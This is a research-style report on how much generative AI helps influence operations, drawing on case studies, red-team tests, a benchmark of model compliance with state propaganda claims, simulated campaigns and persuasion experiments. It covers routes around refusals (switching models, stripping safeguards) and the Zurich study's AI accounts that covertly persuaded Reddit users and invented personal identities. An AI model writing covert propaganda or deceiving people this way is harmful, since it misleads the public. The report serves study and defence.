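Before any of these cases, voice cloning let a single consultant imitate a president. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like Joe Biden's. It suggested that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. Kramer was then a paid consultant for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but said he had acted alone (Fortune, 2024).

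Prosecutors and regulators pursued Kramer, who allegedly hired a magician to make the fake Biden recording (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine*, 2024). The magician told NBC News he was paid $150. An impressionist could have read the same script, so cloning the voice probably saved Kramer a few hundred dollars at most. Kramer also didn't need followers, because telephone companies carried the calls straight to voters. The calls appeared to come from the phone of a former state Democratic Party chair, which gave them some local credibility.

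Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Some voters may have stayed home, but a few thousand calls could not have changed the result even if each had kept one voter away. News coverage of the fake probably reached far more people than the calls did.

The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, 40,000 times what the magician said he was paid for the recording. According to CyberScoop, the commission started from $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls and doubled the total because it considered the conduct egregious. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, as WBUR (2024) reported. A jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, but a federal court later entered a default judgment against him in a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters.

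These penalties would worry a consultant who works under his own name in the country he targets. They are much less of a threat to an anonymous operator abroad, whose main risk is losing an account.

### People who earn money from political personas

Some of the largest audiences for AI-made political content belong to people who want money rather than votes. Their accounts don't quite fit the definition of an influence operation, because the owners may not care what anyone believes, but the owners do hide their identities, publish divisive political material and use tools also available to a lone propagandist.

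One such owner was a man in Pakistan whose Facebook page, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) reports that the page earned him about $1,500 a month through Meta's payments to creators. An AI-generated video of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed the accounts only after the reporters flagged them.

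He told the reporters in Urdu that his English was poor and that he had not looked at the videos' content. The Bureau doubts that he could have missed all the visual clues. Even so, he could publish English material every day without being able to write it. Some of his posts were real protest videos copied from other platforms, which he could have used without AI. AI mainly gave him new videos, captions and a British identity.

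A medical student in India ran an Instagram account as Emily Hart, an invented American nurse who supported Donald Trump. In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, he says he spent 30 minutes to an hour a day on her posts. The account took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers, and within another week it had about 15,000 followers and 20 million views. He earned money by directing followers to a subscription site that allows AI-generated models, where he says he told paying customers that she was artificial.

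He says a local part-time job would have paid about $100 a month for four hours a day. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) reports that the persona earned him a "few thousand dollars a month". If he made $2,000 a month working an hour a day, he earned about 80 times the job's hourly pay. Few gains from generative models in influence work are likely to be this large, though this one was in income rather than influence.

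The student's account had more than 1,300 views for every follower, while Rybar's most successful post in the seven-post batch had about one view for every four followers. Instagram's recommendations must have supplied most of the student's audience. He designed some clips so that people would watch them four to six times, which he believed made Instagram promote them. If every viewer did so, 20 million views would mean only about 3 to 5 million people. He supplied all these figures himself, but even a tenth of that audience would be far more than most covert operations reach.

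He then tried a liberal persona, which failed because, he says, liberal users recognised it as AI and ignored it. Ej Dickson, who reported the story for *Wired*, also thought the second character was less developed, so the two results don't cleanly compare the audiences. They do show that he could not repeat his success at will, even with the same tools and the experience of one successful account.

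Jessica Foster, an invented American soldier, gained more than a million Instagram followers in four months with just over 50 photos and videos, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's count in *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026). The Bangladeshi operator made 300 stories without any known audience, so Foster's success can't have come from the number of posts. Some of her followers may be fake, and nobody has identified her creator, who may not have worked alone.

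Earlier impostors used stolen photographs, and in 2024 some made European influencers appear to be Trump supporters this way. With an image model, a creator can place the same invented woman beside Trump on the day of a news event, and there is no real woman to recognize her photographs and complain. Such accounts can still disappear, as Foster's has, but others have taken its place, according to NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier*.

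### When the platform pays for distribution

A political operator usually has to pay for reach, while a creator in a platform's payment programme gets paid for it. Creators first have to qualify. TikTok requires at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, according to Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms*. After that, each video pays for itself if

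v × r > c

where v is its average number of views, r is the payment per view and c is the cost of making it. Suppose a platform pays 20 cents per thousand views. A video that costs 50 cents to make needs 2,500 views to break even, and one that costs $26 needs 130,000.

The non-profit Reset Tech found more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels that attacked Britain's Labour Party, many with AI-written scripts. The channels published over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to a *Guardian* article quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). At the hypothetical rate, the average video would get about 21,000 views and earn $4.20, which is more than the 50-cent video costs to make but less than the $26 video does. Cheap production can therefore bring in people who could not have made a living this way before, which is a gain at the extensive margin.

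Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the cost of reaching people is the bottleneck and that demand limits misinformation. Video creators are an exception to the first argument when a platform finds their audience and pays them, because the cost of making each video can then determine whether the business is viable. The second argument still holds, because the platform will promote only what people watch.

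Some successful operators still pay people to appear on camera. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes about a dozen YouTube channels whose presenters read scripts that appeared to be written by or with language models. The channels mostly attacked Democratic politicians and received more than 45 million views in a few months. Tani linked several to Virelox, a company that had advertised for presenters at $26 a video. Riddance AI, which tracks AI-made content, thinks the channels used real people to avoid YouTube's AI labels. Virelox's founder, Caleb Chan, said the company was an independent publisher with more than 50 staff and did not use AI-generated presenters or work for political clients.

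One presenter had criticised Trump on a channel that stopped posting in May 2026, when its videos were losing momentum. A few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel, so he was evidently not hired for his opinions. Virelox says it had nothing to do with the pro-Trump channel.

A larger network in Sri Lanka also tailored its posts to its audience. In *Hate for profit* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) identified 128 Facebook pages and groups with a combined 1.6 million followers and members. Most attacked migrants in Britain, but some pages occasionally posted material that supported immigration. ISD took this as further evidence that the network wanted money rather than political change.

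AI was only part of the network's success. Its most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, used images from a real rally. The operators also bought advertisements and took over older pages, including one that had belonged to a Mexican church. Their most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, got 123,000 likes. In an online course, the man behind the network said AI-generated videos went viral up to ten times faster than other content, but he had a financial interest in saying so because he was selling the course. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that he also claims to have earned $300,000 from Facebook pages.

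Two politicians from the Reform UK party shared the network's content. Amplification by a politician meets the Breakout Scale's test for Category Five, the level that Dark Clark reached. ISD did not rate the network, and a rating would not show whether the network changed British politics. But the people behind it, who had no apparent political goal, got the kind of attention that state operations try hard to attract.

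### Do individuals gain most?

Anthropic writes that Claude let actors with few resources run influence operations far beyond what they could have managed alone. The Bangladeshi case supports this for output. On hacking, Anthropic goes further and concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between individuals and states. Influence operations differ from hacking because they need people to watch or read the content, whereas a hack can succeed without the target noticing. Individuals can now produce nearly as much as a small office, but most still lack its audience. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and that state media outlets had the widest real reach.

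Takedown reports make individual operators look less successful than they are, because AI companies often catch them before they have built an audience. News stories about AI influencers have the opposite bias, because journalists tend to find accounts that already have one. We therefore can't judge from either source how well a typical operator does.

A successful lone propagandist would also be hard to recognise. Investigators connected LKM's 70 news sites partly because the sites shared hosting and published similar articles within minutes of each other. One person with one popular account leaves no such pattern and may look like any other opinionated creator. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

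Failures are just as hard to count. The man in Pakistan had paid other creators to teach him how to earn money on Facebook, and says he now teaches students himself. Nobody knows how many people take such courses and never find an audience. The 26 war-news channels that DFRLab studied ranged from 13 subscribers to more than a million. Suppose 10,000 people try and ten of them gain a million followers each. Individuals as a class would gain ten million followers, an average of 1,000 per person, but the typical person would gain almost none.

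Operators can also lose their audiences quickly. YouTube removed most of the channels described in DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025), though only after they had drawn more than five million views. Of the 26 war-news channels, 23 were still active when DFRLab published its findings in March 2026, and similar channels had appeared during its investigation. Someone who wants advertising income can start another channel after a ban, but a small party that loses its page a week before an election may not have time to replace it.

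The gain is also smaller for someone with a fixed message. The Indian student could choose a character that Instagram users wanted to see, and the Sri Lankan pages could post whatever brought in views, but Rudnev's supporters had to defend him. The Bangladeshi operator was in a better position than they were because the Awami League already had supporters who wanted to hear that their opponents were foreign agents. But stories aimed at people who already agree may entertain or mobilise them without winning anyone over.

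Working for a state, as the lone operator in the Emirati case did, may make up for some of these disadvantages. A state could also buy an audience that somebody else has built. Hundreds of Chinese police operators struggled to build an audience, but a person who builds a page of 192,000 followers for advertising income could sell it to a buyer with a political purpose, who would then decide what those followers see.

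## Red-team tests: what one person with a model can build

Takedown reports describe operators a company has already caught, and they rarely include the cost of the work. In a red-team study, researchers try to misuse a system themselves to learn what it makes possible. They know how many people took part and how much they spent, and they can test models that no company monitors.

### Content without a staff

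In April 2023 a developer using the name Nea Paw started building CounterCloud, an automated propaganda site. The software collected articles and tweets, selected those worth answering and used OpenAI's models to write rebuttals under the names of invented journalists. It also added pictures, reader comments and audio clips of a newsreader. Within a month it could run unsupervised, and Paw left it alone for three days with instructions to oppose Russia and Donald Trump. The project took two months and the system cost less than $400 a month to run, according to Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023).

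CounterCloud produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day for about $400 a month, or about 19 cents per item. At the prices Recorded Future's vendors charged for short articles, 600 articles a month would have cost $9,000 to $27,000. Paw considered 90% of the output convincing, but did not test it on readers. Paw also estimated that $4,000 a month would pay for 200 articles a day. That is ten times the output for ten times the money, so a large organisation could buy more text than an individual but would not pay less per article.

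These costs leave out most of an operation. Paw kept the site behind a password and never sent the tweets, so CounterCloud needed no fake accounts and had no readers. The $400 also excludes two months of a programmer's time.

People who can't program can hire a developer. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, a writer describes paying a freelancer to build a site that automatically rewrote mainstream news to favour one candidate in a real US Senate race. The site was ready within hours. Building a partisan news site is evidently no longer a serious obstacle for an individual, but CopyCop already had dozens of such sites, and hardly anyone shared them.

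Paw later spent another two weeks rebuilding CounterCloud with an open-weight model, and the new version worked almost as well. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave small models the harder task of maintaining a political persona across many discussions. All four models ran on ordinary hardware, and one comes built into Google's Chrome browser.

Olejnik wrote eight personas, ranging from far left to far right, with styles such as "aggressive" and "sarcastic". Each model played each persona in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In every discussion, it replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies, and the models never refused.

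A language model then scored how well each reply matched the persona's style, tone and political stance. Median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. The choice of model explained at most 5% of the variation in these scores, while persona design mattered much more. An operator would therefore have gained little by switching between these models, though Olejnik did not compare them with the largest models.

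The far-left and far-right personas were more extreme when replying to an opposing comment. Depending on the model, 69% to 85% of those replies counted as extreme, compared with 42% to 64% of direct replies. This might suit an operator who wants to start fights, but not one who wants to win a community's trust. The models also followed length instructions poorly. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, but at most a quarter of any model's direct replies came within 20% of that.

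No person read the replies for the study, and the model that scored them was also one of the four that wrote them. The scores show that a model could recognise the personas, but Reddit users might still have found them unconvincing.

Olejnik argues that the personas' consistency could also give them away, because an account that keeps the same stance and rhetoric in every discussion might be automated. However, committed partisans are consistent too, and the study did not measure how often a test for consistency would flag real people. Even a small error rate would matter. If 100 of 10,000 accounts were fake, a test that caught 90% of the fakes but also flagged 5% of the real accounts would flag 90 fake accounts and 495 real ones. About 85% of the flagged accounts would then belong to real people. Investigators would need other evidence, such as shared infrastructure, before removing anyone.

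Olejnik concludes that small organisations and individuals can now run operations that used to need well-resourced teams, and that the remaining obstacle is the effort of connecting the parts. These parts include a memory for each persona, rules for deciding when to act and access to the platforms, none of which the study tested. Olejnik does not list an audience, which most operators in takedown reports lacked.

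### Which models comply

An operator also needs a model that doesn't refuse to help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight companies on claims from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets and accounts. Its monitoring system collects about a million items a week and extracts claims that would be harmful if many people believed them. It removes those that a fact-check finds to be true, then samples 50 new claims for the test.

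The researchers asked each model to create content supporting each claim, using four versions of the request. The simplest just asked for a social media post, and the most elaborate gave the model a role, such as campaigner. A response counted as compliant if it contained the claim in a form at least as harmful as the original. A separate model judged the responses and agreed with human raters 92.3% of the time.

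Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The table shows some of the results and two control tests, one using uncontroversial political facts and the other using well-documented criticism of China.

| Model | Complied with state-backed claims | Complied with uncontroversial claims | Complied with criticism of China |
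|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku complied with only 70% of the uncontroversial control requests, so its low figure partly reflects caution about political posts in general. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both Chinese, became far less helpful when a claim criticised China, while GLM 5.2, also Chinese, showed almost no such bias. An opponent of Beijing would therefore find Kimi and DeepSeek much less useful than a Chinese state office would, but could choose a different model.

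An operator needs only one compliant model that writes well enough, so the average across models is a poor measure of what operators can do. Ministral 14B can run on a good home computer, and an operator can switch to it when a stricter model refuses. The Chinese police operators similarly ran their campaign against Sanae Takaichi without ChatGPT.

Musser's cost model gives a rough estimate of what refusals cost. If a person has to check every response, a model breaks even when about 25% of its drafts are usable. If every compliant response were usable, Haiku's usable share would be well below 25%, while Ministral 14B would save about 72% of the cost of writing. This estimate overstates the cost of Haiku's refusals, because people can recognise a refusal at a glance and software can often discard it.

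The plain request for a post produced the highest compliance, so a beginner did not need an elaborate pretext. An experienced operator could still do better by trying many more variations than the four in the test.

Compliant models also differ in what they write. The three Ministral models made the claim more harmful in 62% to 67% of their responses, often by inventing details. One response added an accusation about turning pathogens into weapons. Operators who want outrage may welcome this, but a state with a carefully worded message may not. Invented details also give fact-checkers something to disprove. GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but toned the claim down in 35% of its responses.

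Safeguards can also weaken from one model version to the next. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13% of the requests, up from about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

All the requests were in English, so InfoOps Bench doesn't test whether models comply more readily in Spanish, Armenian or Swahili. Quelle and colleagues expect they do, because other research has found weaker safeguards in languages with less training data. If so, operators who target small language communities would face fewer refusals. These operators are also the most likely to have trouble finding human writers.

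Operators can also remove a model's safeguards, as CopyCop did. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* found exploitable weaknesses in all eight models it tested. It reports an 80% success rate for misusing open-source models by removing their safety constraints. Large offices have more engineers for this work, but they have little to gain from it because existing models already comply 91% of the time.

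The benchmark covers only one step of an operation, writing a post. Even for that step, the uplift may be small, because a state outlet has already published the claim and an operator could copy it for free. A model mainly adds different wording for each account. Quelle and colleagues say they measured whether models would help with a campaign, not whether the posts would change anyone's beliefs.

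### Campaigns in front of simulated audiences

Running many personas also takes planning and management. In two studies, language models did this work on simulated platforms where models also played the public.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, created a platform with 50 users. Ten of them were operators who promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were based on real Twitter users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against. In one version the operators knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they also reviewed their results and agreed on a strategy every five rounds. The researchers ran each version three times.

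When the operators did not know who their teammates were, 82% of their reshares went to one another's posts. The share rose to 96% when they knew their teammates' names, and was 94% when they also discussed strategy. Giving the operators a list of names therefore achieved most of the coordination. If this holds outside the simulation, one person could run a team of AI personas without much management, which would help an individual more than an organisation that already has managers.

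The effect on the simulated public was smaller. Ordinary users reshared each operator post 0.75 times on average in the first version and 1.19 times in the third. The number of comments they left did not change, and the audience did not become more diverse.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a complete campaign, from studying the audience to revising the strategy. In the main experiments, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, and a separate manager tracked progress and issued guidance. The researchers compared each run with a matched run that had the same civilians but no operators or manager. They measured the campaign's effect as

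effect = (change in civilians' views with operators) − (change without operators)

The researchers repeated each comparison 13 times. On a 0-to-10 scale, the campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant. A larger run showed that the system could work with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

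In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik describes how the models ran the campaign from beginning to end, adjusting it in response to their own measurements. This is good evidence that models can do much of a campaign manager's work, but not that the campaign would have found an audience, because the researchers had to decide in advance how posts would spread and how people would react.

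In *IO Factory*, each time a simulated civilian encountered a relevant post, the software calculated how far the civilian's view should move. It multiplied several numbers, including the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in the source and an update rate that the researchers chose. Doubling the update rate would double the movement from each post, unless the civilian reached the end of the scale. The statistical tests show that the campaign reliably moved the simulated civilians under these rules, but not that the rules describe real people. The same language model wrote the propaganda, chose the civilians' actions and judged the posts' persuasiveness.

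Reach depends on similar assumptions. About half of the civilians in *IO Factory* interacted with an operator, but one in every 11 accounts belonged to the operation. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the share was one in five. Each user received up to 100 recommended posts per round, half chosen at random from accounts the user did not follow. A new account could hardly avoid being seen on a platform with only 50 users, but it can easily go unnoticed on X.

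Olejnik and colleagues leave platform moderation to future work, although it removes many of the accounts used in real operations. They also say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The comparison in *IO Factory* does not measure uplift either. Its run without operators corresponds to B0, no operation at all, so the difference is the effect of the whole campaign. Estimating what the language models added would require a third run, corresponding to B1, with human operators or older, scripted bots. Even then, the result would apply only to the simulated public.

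### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

AI companies can test a model before releasing it, which might reveal a risk before operators exploit it. For its early 2025 system card for o3-mini, a document describing the model's safety tests, OpenAI used the same Reddit forum as Olejnik and had human raters compare the model's persuasiveness with that of people. Such a test can show whether a model writes better arguments than its predecessor, but it doesn't measure whether an operator could get anyone to read them.

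OpenAI's safety policy used to track persuasion as a dangerous capability. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in late 2023, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each of the four categories from low to critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) does not include persuasion among its three tracked categories. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. It would therefore rely on the kind of monitoring that produces takedown reports instead of assessing this risk before release.

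OpenAI's revised framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion may have failed on novelty or measurability, since propaganda is much older than AI and its effects are hard to measure. But a risk that is hard to measure can still be serious, and dropping the tests makes it harder to learn how serious.

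*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the framework's new version, objects that OpenAI did not even include persuasion among the categories it set aside for further research. The reviewer had thought it a strength of the original framework that it covered persuasion, because similar policies at other companies did not. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute also criticised the decision, according to the institute's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, and that AI's persuasive abilities in politics were still contested.

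Investigations into misuse begin only after operators have the model. Persuasion tests could show beforehand whether its text is improving enough to matter to actors who already have an audience.

### A controlled trial of uplift

None of these studies compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. A controlled trial could do this by randomly assigning matched teams to work with or without a generative model, with the same time, budget and goal for every team. Teams without a model would need their next best tools, such as translation software and money for freelancers. Teams with a model should be free to switch to another after a refusal, as real operators do.

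The trial would need several kinds of team, including people working alone, small activist groups, marketing firms and experienced media offices, so that researchers could compare their gains in absolute and relative terms. Besides how much each team publishes, researchers should record how many accounts survive, how many real people see the content and whether those people's views or behaviour change.

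A further random assignment could test whether distribution is the bottleneck. Half of the teams would receive accounts with an established audience, and the other half would start with new accounts. If distribution is the bottleneck, a model should add few readers for teams with new accounts and many more for teams with an audience. If the model adds many readers in both groups, producing content was an obstacle.

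Such a trial would have to be large, because a few posts usually attract most of the views. Suppose, for example, that about two thirds of teams get between one seventh and seven times the typical number of readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in readership, researchers would need about 130 teams with the model and 130 without it. Testing whether the model multiplies one kind of team's readership by twice as much as another's would take about four times as many teams, or more than 1,000 in total. Measuring output would take far fewer teams, which may be one reason researchers know so much more about it.

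Running a covert political campaign on real voters would be unethical. Researchers could instead recruit people who agree to use a closed platform for several months and see posts from hidden campaigns on harmless subjects. Participants would need to be free to ignore posts and choose whom to follow, and moderators would need to remove fake accounts at a realistic rate. But people who know some accounts are fake may be more suspicious than usual, and a closed platform has no outside editors or influencers for a campaign to win over.

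Teams could also promote real charities openly on public platforms, with truthful content. This would test how well they produce content and distribute it to a real audience, but not whether a fake persona can win trust or avoid removal. Running both trials would cover more of an operation than either alone, though results with a charity might not carry over to political propaganda.

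## Persuasion experiments: does better text overcome distrust?

A model could also help an operation by making each reader more likely to change their mind, even if the operation reached no more people than before. Persuasion experiments can measure this effect because the researchers supply the readers.

### Propaganda articles by GPT-3

In an early test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared articles by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with articles by professional propagandists. Among people who read neither, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read real propaganda.

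The gain from GPT-3 therefore depended on what an actor already had. A newcomer with no writers would have gained 19 percentage points compared with publishing nothing, while an office that already employed the original propagandists would have lost 4 points. Wack and colleagues found no gain at DCWeekly either, where the model's articles were about as convincing as the copied ones. People in the GPT-3 study had only just read the articles, so the figures don't show how long the effect lasted.

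Current models write much better than GPT-3. But the strongest evidence that they persuade better than skilled people comes from conversations, where a model can answer objections.

### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI against several kinds of human persuader. Paid participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

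| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well placed to succeed. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

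The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

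An operator willing to lie therefore gives up little persuasive power. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar result with 3,996 Americans, whose belief in a conspiracy theory rose or fell depending on what the model argued. However, a later correction could reverse the false belief. The conversations promoting a conspiracy theory also had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterward, so people convinced by a model may not pass the claim on.

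The AI's speed is less useful to a covert operation, because an account posing as a person will look suspicious if it sends 300 words within a second in a private chat. At human speed, the model would be about as persuasive as a coached debater, which is still roughly twice as persuasive as an ordinary online worker. Most operations employ people closer to the ordinary worker, often writing in a foreign language, so the gain could be substantial. It may be smaller in practice, because propaganda staff can paste in prepared text, which the experiment prevented its human persuaders from doing.

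Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The canvassers may be better in person than by text, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour.

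Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. In an earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. An operation trying to influence an election would therefore need to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

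### Eight weeks of covert argument

In everyday use, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, so a covert persuader has to wait for a relevant topic to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

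Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users have a persuasive conversation.

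The experiment does not show that people resist an argument better when its purpose is hidden, because the two groups also differed in how much argument they read. Many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which would limit a covert operator too. Repeated arguments had eight weeks to build up, but their combined effect was evidently very small.

The 21 points from the open conversation probably wouldn't last either. If they faded as fast as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 3 points would remain after ten months.

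### The Reddit experiment

University of Zurich researchers tested covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Olejnik and OpenAI used in their tests. Members award a "delta" to commenters who lead them to reconsider an opinion. For each post, models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best, and the account published it after an average delay of about 15 minutes.

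The team reported interim results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Replies based only on the post won a delta 17% of the time. Replies that also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from earlier posts, won one 18% of the time. The personal information added almost nothing, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The rate was 9% for replies from a model trained on past winning comments and 3% for ordinary human comments.

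The comparison with people is much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI methods, but not to AI or human commenters. The human figure covers anyone who replied, even with little effort, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. If none of the dropped posts would have earned a delta, the best method's rate would have been about 8%. A delta is also a public concession made at the time, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone's opinion had really changed.

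Other researchers can't examine a finished version of the study because the team withdrew the preprint after a scandal. The researchers had not told the forum's members or moderators about the experiment while it was running. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

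*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience, so it is unclear how many deltas it earned through its arguments and how many through an invented life story. A real operation would use invented life stories too, but an ethical study can't easily repeat this part of the test.

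Despite these problems, the experiment is good evidence that a small team can run such accounts without being noticed. The Zurich team reported that no forum user suggested during those four months that AI had written the comments. The accounts also gained more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

### Getting people to listen

Nearly all these experiments start with someone who has agreed to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The average shift among everyone an operation contacts is

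average shift = e × d

where e is the share who engage with the message and d is the average shift among those who do. The experiments measure d and set e close to 1 by paying people.

For a covert operator, e may be tiny. Outside the laboratory, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*. If those 73 people moved by 12.9 points, the average across all 8,000 would move by about 0.12 points. An ordinary person who was much less convincing but got 3% of the same people to talk would move the average slightly more, by 0.14 points.

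A message that needs no reply can reach more people than a conversation. The models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, so the written message had about two thirds of the effect. If 10,000 people would read a message, roughly 7,000 of them would have to hold a conversation for the conversations to have a larger total effect. The advantage of conversation may be smaller still, because Argyle (2025) found little evidence that interaction or personal targeting added much to the effect of one generic message.

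Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers getting people's attention harder than being persuasive. He reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. A campaign could therefore persuade about 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money. That gain is far smaller than the increase in output that a model offers a lone operator.

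Reach also varies far more than persuasiveness. In Rybar's batch of posts, the most viewed post had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed, while the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was less than three times as persuasive as an ordinary online worker. An account with few followers can't make up for its smaller reach by arguing better.

### What people know about the source

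Readers who know that a machine wrote a message seem to find it just as convincing. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the messages moved their views by almost 10 points whichever label they saw. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person.

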